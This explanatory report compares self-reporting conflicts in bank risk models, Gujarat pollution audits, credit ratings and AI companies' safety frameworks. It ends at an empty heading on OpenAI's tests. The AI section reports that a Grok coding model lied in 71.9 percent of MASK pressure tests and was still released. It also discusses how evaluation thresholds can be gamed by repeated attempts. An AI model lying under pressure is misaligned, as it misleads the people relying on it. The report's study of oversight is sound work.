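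Some of this variation must be honest disagreement, because banks use different data and methods. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared default estimates from nine large US banks and found that they differed widely, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) attributes some of the disagreement between lenders to their credit models, and some to incentives or private information.

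Honest disagreement explains why estimates differ, but not why they should be lower at banks that are short of capital. Plosser and Santos considered whether those banks were more tolerant of risk or more selective about which loans they joined. The link between low capital and low estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself over time and adjusted for how many of the available loans it joined. The link was also stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates of low-capital banks explained the interest rates those banks charged less well, which suggests that the banks left out information they used when setting prices.

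The study compares banks' estimates with each other, not with actual defaults, so it cannot show whether the median itself was too low. Some banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet determine their capital. Their incentive to prepare favourable models was weaker because any saving would come later. Plosser and Santos kept their main finding in the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018).

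### Back-testing and under-reported trading risk

Banks also use internal models to measure the risk of the securities and currencies they trade. The usual measure is value at risk, or VaR. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of €10 million at the 99 percent level, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred.

Supervisors back-test the claim by counting the days when losses exceed the reported figure. An accurate model should produce two or three of these exceptions a year. The capital requirement is the ten-day VaR multiplied by a factor, which is 3 for up to four exceptions a year and rises with each further exception to 4 at ten or more.

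A bank can gain by understating its VaR despite the penalty. Suppose trading losses follow a normal distribution and a bank reports only 90 percent of its true VaR. It should expect four or five exceptions a year, and it has about an even chance of escaping the penalty. A bank with a true ten-day VaR of €100 million that reports €70 million would expect about 13 exceptions and face the highest factor. Its capital requirement would still be only 4 × €70 million, or €280 million, compared with €300 million if it reported the true figure. The higher factor alone cannot deter a large understatement, so supervisors also need to make the bank correct its model.

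A delayed penalty is especially weak when a bank needs capital now. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers the VaR reports and exceptions of 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Across 497 quarterly observations, the banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from accurate models. But the average was only 0.09 in 2002–06 and rose to 1.52 during the 2007–09 financial crisis.

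Market turmoil explains part of the increase, so Begley and colleagues adjusted for conditions that affected all banks in a quarter and for lasting differences between banks. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the sample average. Greater risk-taking does not explain the result, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, not breach it more often.

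A bank's model might still fail for innocent reasons just when losses reduce its capital. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the penalty threshold. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth. After the fifth, much of the penalty already applies, so the bank has less to lose from understating its risk. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. This supports the incentive explanation if the quality of banks' models does not also change abruptly at five exceptions. That assumption seems likely to hold but is hard to prove.

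Banks can lower the reported figure through many legitimate choices. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examined the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data, and found that banks with little equity choose less conservative methods. An inspector could approve each of these choices separately and still approve a figure that is too low. Begley and colleagues also point out that Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting ignores changes in the value of capital over time, but a bank in a crisis may accept a larger penalty later in return for a smaller requirement today.

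### Benchmarks and limits on estimates

Back-testing works faster for trading than for lending, because markets produce results every day, while a safe borrower may take years to default. For loans, supervisors can compare banks' risk estimates instead. They ask several banks to assess the same borrowers, either real ones in shared loans or hypothetical ones in a benchmark portfolio, and question the banks whose estimates are unusually low.

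Benchmarking can show that one bank is more optimistic than the others, but not that the whole industry is too optimistic. Plosser and Santos add that banks may start reporting what they expect other banks to report, which would make the estimates more alike without making them more accurate. Shared loans are also large, and estimates for most small companies can't be compared this way.

Closer inspection can help with the loans that no other bank has assessed. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. In the United States, supervisors station examiners permanently at the largest banks, and some people propose doing the same at AI companies.

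The Basel Committee adopted a set of limits in December 2017, including an input floor, which is a minimum default probability that a bank must use even if its model gives a lower one. The committee set the floor for company loans at 0.05 percent. In the safest quarter of the German loans, the average reported probability was 0.06 percent and the actual default rate was 0.53 percent. The floor would therefore have raised only the lowest estimates and left most of the gap.

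### The output floor

The 2017 agreement also limits the total saving a bank can get from using its own models. Under the agreement's output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. The floor does not apply to individual loans.

Suppose two banks each have €10 billion of unsecured loans to companies, all with a standard weight of 100 percent. One bank holds only loans like those in the safest quarter of the German figures, and the other holds equal amounts from all four quarters. For each bank, the standard requirement is 8 percent, or €800 million, and the floor is 72.5 percent of that, or €580 million.

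| | Only the safest loans | All four groups equally |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement from the bank's estimates | €190 million | €650 million |
| Requirement with the floor | €580 million | €650 million |
| Requirement using actual defaults | €610 million | €940 million |

The floor recovers nearly all of the shortfall at the first bank. It recovers none at the second, because that bank's estimates, though too low, still put its capital requirement above the floor. A floor of this kind prevents extreme savings, but a bank can still gain by understating its risk until its requirement falls to the floor.

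The agreement takes effect only when governments and regulators adopt it, and Behn and colleagues noted in 2021 that bank lobby groups were resisting. The EU introduced the floor at 50 percent in January 2025 and scheduled it to rise to 55 percent in 2026 and reach the full 72.5 percent in 2030. Until the end of 2032, however, EU banks may calculate the floor with a weight of 65 percent for a company without a credit rating if they estimate the company's probability of default at 0.5 percent or less. For the first bank in the example, this would lower the floor from €580 million to €377 million. The concession also makes the floor depend partly on the estimates that the floor is supposed to limit. It could cover many borrowers, since only 0.1 percent of the companies in the German sample had an external rating.

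The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version to January 2027. The United States already had a stricter limit, because a 2010 law stops large banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement. In July 2023, US regulators proposed ending the use of internal credit models for capital requirements and adding a 72.5 percent floor for the remaining models. Banks campaigned against the proposal, which would have raised their requirements. In September 2024, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced plans to revise it.

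### The case for keeping internal models

A return to fixed weights would also bring back the incentive to lend to the riskiest borrower in each class. An output floor partly restores this incentive, because a bank at the floor no longer saves capital by lending to a safer company with the same standard weight. Regulators can also set a fixed weight too low. The economist Viral Acharya has argued that low weights on mortgage-backed securities attracted so much investment that the securities became a danger to the whole financial system.

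Internal models partly worked as intended. Behn and colleagues found that the approved models were better at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not, even though they understated overall risk. After the reform, the banks that used them expanded lending most to companies with low estimated risk, but the models understated risk most for those companies. Large banks also gained business from smaller ones that could not afford the models.

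Supervisors could write the models themselves to remove the bank's control over the method. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to the weaknesses of any fixed model. They favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. Supervisors could also keep the banks' ranking of borrowers but correct the level of estimated default risk, using default records from many banks. Pooled records would reveal a shortfall that can't be detected in one model covering 200 borrowers, though supervisors would still have to wait for enough borrowers to default.

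## Factory pollution in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, a state in western India, factories used to choose their own outside pollution auditors and negotiate the fee. This conflict of interest is less obvious than that of a bank producing its own risk estimates, because an outside auditor's report looks more independent. A field experiment changed how auditors were chosen and paid for half of a group of factories, so it gives unusually direct evidence of how these arrangements affect an auditor's report.

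### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring yearly outside audits of factories with high pollution potential. The audits supplemented inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which was short of staff and responsible for about 20,000 plants. National law sets the minimum pollution standards, so the factories did not write the limits. Auditors visited each factory three times a year, measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and sent their report to the factory and the board.

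The scheme required audit teams to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, but it did very little to check their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the required measurements. A factory could shop around for a lenient auditor, who could also charge less by inventing readings instead of paying for laboratory tests.

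Manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never acted on them. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives" (Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, 2016). The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement.

### How the trial worked

Duflo and colleagues ran the trial with the board in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 of the factories to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

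Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. If one visit in five led to a re-check, an auditor who invented readings on ten visits had an 11 percent chance of avoiding a re-check.

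In the first year, auditors faced no stated penalty for a poor result on the re-checks. In the second, their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked factories under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. About six months after the last audits, the researchers sent teams to measure pollution at factories in both groups.

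### Why readings gathered just below the limit

The re-checks showed that auditors under the old system had reported far too many factories as compliant. The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Particle readings under the old system | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| From 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
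| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Auditors reported 93 percent of factories as within the limit, when only 41 percent were.

As with the sperm whale lengths that Japan reported, a cluster right at the legal limit is suspicious. But factories, unlike whales, can adjust to a limit, and might save money by running their filters just hard enough to comply. The government might also have set the limit where most factories could barely meet it, which would be a form of regulatory capture. In either case, the re-checks should also have found most factories just below the limit. They found only 19 percent there and well over half above it, so auditors must have invented or altered many readings.

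A reading just under the limit kept the factory out of trouble and probably attracted less attention than a very low one. Making up the reading also saved the auditor the cost of measuring. The re-checks found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some factories were cleaner than their audit reports showed.

Advance notice of audits does not seem to fully explain why auditors reported lower pollution than the unannounced re-checks found. Factories could have run their pollution controls just for the auditor's visit, so even an honest audit might have produced a lower reading. But factories under the new system also knew their audit dates, and their auditors' readings came much closer to the re-checks.

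Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 84.5 percent of readings as within the limits, compared with 55.7 percent in the re-checks. The new system reduced this gap of 28.8 percentage points by 23.4 points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued. For particles, 39 percent of auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

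### Less pollution, but little more compliance

Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, reports this as a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely high readings under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

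The share of readings within the legal limits was 57 percent under the old system and less than three percentage points higher under the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, many of which probably stayed above the limits.

The board's penalties help explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. Accurate audits raised the chance of detection for every factory, but the penalty was large only for the worst polluters.

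### Which of the changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, because 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. They argue that the parts depended on one another. Without re-checks, a factory could still bribe the auditor assigned to it. If factories could choose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to be lenient despite the re-checks, because a lenient reputation brings in business. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory work would have a reason to skip it.

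In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the result did not come from using better auditors. When the researchers compared these firms' readings with the re-checks, the difference between the two systems was in the same direction but less certain.

The accuracy bonuses probably helped. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the old system. But the researchers introduced the bonuses for all factories under the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

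The bonuses alone would not have made honest work more profitable than inventing readings for a typical auditor. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit. An accurate auditor who earned 52,500 rupees therefore kept 26,500, while one who invented every reading kept 35,000 even in the lowest pay band. On these averages, honesty paid only if auditors expected to lose future work or their certification for false readings. The re-checks made that threat credible. They also appear to have improved reporting at factories under the old system, where auditors were more accurate after a surprise re-check at one of their clients.

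### What the trial leaves open

The trial lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges doing the re-checks might have started to collude with auditors. About 30 percent of the factories filed no report in a given year, although the official penalty was closure. Accurate auditing reveals nothing about these factories, which may have included the dirtiest.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They caution that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. A pollution auditor can take samples at an unfamiliar factory in a day, but a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so they suggest longer assignments in fields like finance. The same conflict of interest existed in every audit market they knew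 of, because the audited party hired the auditor. AI developers often choose their own outside evaluators too.

### A partial reform

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012. These changes were delayed until 2015 because the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, had to consent to any changes. Since then, factories have paid a fixed fee, and software has matched them with auditors at random. Neither the board's officials nor the auditors can influence the choice. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020) shows that the board was still assigning auditors at random that year.

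The board adopted only some of the tested reforms, although J-PAL's case study describes it as having adopted them. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reported in its review *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board had still not introduced on-site re-checks. Its officials read the audit reports themselves instead. A former official said the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions, and 3ie suspected that the reason was a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The changes approved in 2012 also left out the accuracy bonuses. Gujarat therefore kept the reforms that stop factories from choosing their own auditors, but not the re-checks that expose auditors who invent readings. The review gives no figures on whether audit reports stayed accurate.

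Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but did not adopt them. Neither state had a system of outside auditors to reform, and both continued to let factories certify their own compliance.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment and bar auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit, but leave fees and payment to later guidelines. They also let auditors accept assignments from companies, without explaining how this fits with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so many boards may lack the staff to act on accurate reports.

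### When a rating agency changed who paid

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors who wanted the grades used to pay for them. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. In the four years between, the two agencies graded the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

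*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's grades with Moody's as a benchmark. While investors paid S&P, its grades were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its grades rose to Moody's level. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was stronger, because either S&P could expect higher fees or the borrower was weaker.

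Unlike the change Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat, this one was not assigned at random, but comparing S&P with Moody's helps rule out changes in the economy that affected both agencies. The comparison does not show which grades were more accurate, because S&P might have been too strict before 1974. Still, a general correction for strictness would not obviously favour the bonds that brought in higher fees.

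Issuer payment became much more controversial after the 2008 financial crisis. Agencies had given top grades to many securities built from risky mortgages, which later suffered heavy losses. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on one agency's grades for collateralised debt obligations, which bundle many debts together. The agency's internal surveillance team had judged these securities more accurately than the more commercial ratings team, whose grades the agency sold. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

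Moody's had charged issuers for more than three decades before the crisis, so the payment method alone cannot explain why its ratings failed when they did. Moody's employees testified to Congress that the company had focused more on revenue and market share after it went public. A study by Strobl and Xia, also cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

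The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer payment. It points out that even among mortgage securities in the crisis, those with higher grades defaulted less often over ten years. So the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but the grades could still have been too high overall, just as the estimates from German banks' models were too low.

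Having investors pay for credit ratings again might introduce a different bias. In a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so they benefit when a risky, high-yielding bond is rated highly. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, the researchers who paid the auditors gained nothing when a factory passed.

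## AI companies' safety frameworks

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, set their own safety limits. Many publish a safety framework, which states what dangers the company tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and who decides. The company then runs most of the tests and judges the results. By contrast, the factories in Gujarat could once pick a lenient auditor, but national law set their pollution limits.

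### From a danger to a decision on release

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. The policy's treatment of biological weapons shows how a framework operates.

Anthropic first names a danger, in this case that a model might help someone build a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers help that a well-funded team could otherwise get only from one of a few hundred leading specialists.

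The company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Evaluations test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In an uplift trial, for example, researchers give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do on a related task. If the model is too capable, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards include automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls against theft of the model. Executives decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

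These steps need more judgement than measuring particles from a chimney. Anthropic puts no number on "significantly", and test results depend on how hard testers try. A model that completes a task in 10 percent of attempts will complete it at least once in ten attempts about 65 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. If the company set its limit at 50 percent, the model would fall below it with one attempt and above it with ten. In its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations under its first policy had left out basic techniques of this kind.

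Anthropic has found it even harder to define a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. A model can cross it if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a model does not cross the threshold if its contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes. This is defensible, because progress would then probably continue at the same rate. But Anthropic builds the model, estimates how fast AI would have progressed without it, and decides what counts as a doubling.

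### Who decides and who amends the rules

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each write their own framework, build the models and run evaluations, sometimes with outside testers. None of them needs an outsider's permission to change its thresholds. They differ more in who judges the results.

Anthropic's staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer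 also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them since February.

Anthropic must commission an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Each year a third party separately checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right decisions.

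OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

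OpenAI had a Preparedness team that assessed the most severe AI risks. The company disbanded it in late July 2026 and divided its work among other teams, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026).

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a decision on release. They also urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

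### Early commitments and later revisions

In July 2023 seven US companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, and nine more joined later. Safety frameworks became common after the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish one by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, which no government had to approve. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

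Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with the evaluation group METR in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, argued for starting with imperfect "if-then commitments" and revising them in use. Under such a commitment, a company must have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. Even a flawed first version has benefits. A company that commits publicly has a reason to build the safeguards in time, because missing its own target would be embarrassing. Legislators also find it easier to require what companies already do, and staff defining a threshold must work out how an ability could lead to harm.

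Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making the company's filters against questions about biological weapons much harder to bypass, which required many departments with other priorities to cooperate. This is one insider's judgement, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He also thinks rigid promises can do harm, because employees may satisfy the wording of a rule they consider unreasonable and neglect work that would reduce risk more.

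A company that writes its own safety rules can revise a rule because it is inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months in the next version of its policy, explaining that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. It began applying that standard the same month. Anthropic explained that few employees could carry out such a theft and that misuse by ordinary users was the more likely danger. Both explanations are plausible, and the three-day delay was trivial. But Anthropic itself found the breach, judged how serious it was and rewrote the rule, so outsiders had only its explanation to rely on.

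### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what the twelve companies had committed to do. The researchers, at the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored every framework on every criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

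Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| | Best existing commitments combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
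| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow most from older industries without waiting for new research. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero. Only Anthropic, which scored 75 percent, described such a post in detail. Three others scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Risk executives and internal auditors are supposed to challenge decisions that would make the company money. Boeing's authorised representatives had a comparable duty, though, so creating these posts would not guarantee that executives listened.

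Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important actions, including pausing development. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Nobody can show that a company has accepted too much risk if it has not said how much it will accept.

The scores measure only whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A firm with a good internal audit team that it never mentions would score zero for it. Siméon Campos, lead author of the standard behind the criteria, also worked on the assessment. Other experts might choose different criteria or weights. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

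In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company had weak security or that it had good security but didn't disclose it.

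The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, looked at companies' conduct as well as their documents. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades. It also sent the companies 34 questions about topics such as whistleblowing, external testing and internal use of models.

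| | Overall grade | Safety framework | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

A company's grade depends partly on whether it answers the questions and whether it endorses a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so companies gain marks for supporting the institute's campaigns. The answers are also the companies' own accounts of their conduct. The index is still useful for comparing companies, and its reviewers agree with Stelling and colleagues that even Anthropic, the top scorer in both exercises, has large gaps. But neither team could enter a company and repeat its tests, as the engineering colleges did at factories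 in Gujarat.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

A vague threshold makes it hard to show that a company has broken its own rule. xAI, which develops the Grok models, adopted an unusually precise one in August 2025. The company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally. xAI published the full framework six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul.

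One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, which scored 71.9 percent. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies and alleged breaches of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she reports that xAI considered the limit irrelevant because it had designed the model for coding. She argues that the danger of losing control may be greater with a coding model, because it can carry out long tasks on its own.

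xAI has a reasonable point about the test, since MASK may say little about how a model behaves when it writes code. The company could have exempted coding models when it wrote the rule a week earlier. Instead it published a score well above its limit in its own report on the model and released the model anyway. The measurement seems to have been honest, and the problem lay in xAI's judgement of what the score meant.

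A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit. One such result is much weaker evidence of manipulation than Japan's thousands of sperm whales. But it is not very reassuring, because a score near 50 percent on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 49 percent does not show that the model's true rate was below the limit.

### Google's evaluations of Deep Think

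Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google said that it had also run additional evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and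 that users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

The timing makes that inference plausible but does not prove it. The complaint does not depend on it, however, because Google's promise is about the updated system's performance, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. In Google's favour, solving puzzles is not a dangerous ability, and the additional evaluations may have been thorough enough for Google to have kept its promise. Google did not point to any published results, so nobody outside the company could check.

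### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Unlike xAI and Google, Anthropic changed its rule openly. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also promised not to train models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced these commitments with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

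Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It also promises a delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In any other situation it may still pause but has not promised to. Its recommendations for the whole industry remain demanding, and it says openly that it cannot commit to following them on its own.

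Anthropic argues that risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

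Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a further reason. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the business. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a personal interest in the company. His admission of pressure is more credible than his defense of the decisions, because the admission does not help Anthropic.

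Kaplow and Shavell's condition for honest self-reporting is that a company must expect to lose no more by reporting a violation than by hiding it. This explains the pressure to call a model safe. Suppose a pause would cost the company $60 million, and hiding a crossed threshold would cost it $100 million if outsiders found out. If the chance of discovery is 0.2, hiding it costs $20 million on average, so the company does better by hiding it. By removing the automatic pause, Anthropic made it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, but it also made the admission less useful, because it no longer automatically stops the company from proceeding. The Montreal Protocol's members made admission easier by offering Russia help when it confessed that it would miss its deadline, but they still required it to stop making CFCs.

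Critics disagree about how serious the change was. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes it as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Others recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy was binding. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

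*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not keep, and it values the new Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

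By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had also found weakened or abandoned pause promises at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In April 2025, ten months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When several companies adopt such conditions, one careless developer can give the others grounds to relax their requirements.

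### When OpenAI's own tests went against it

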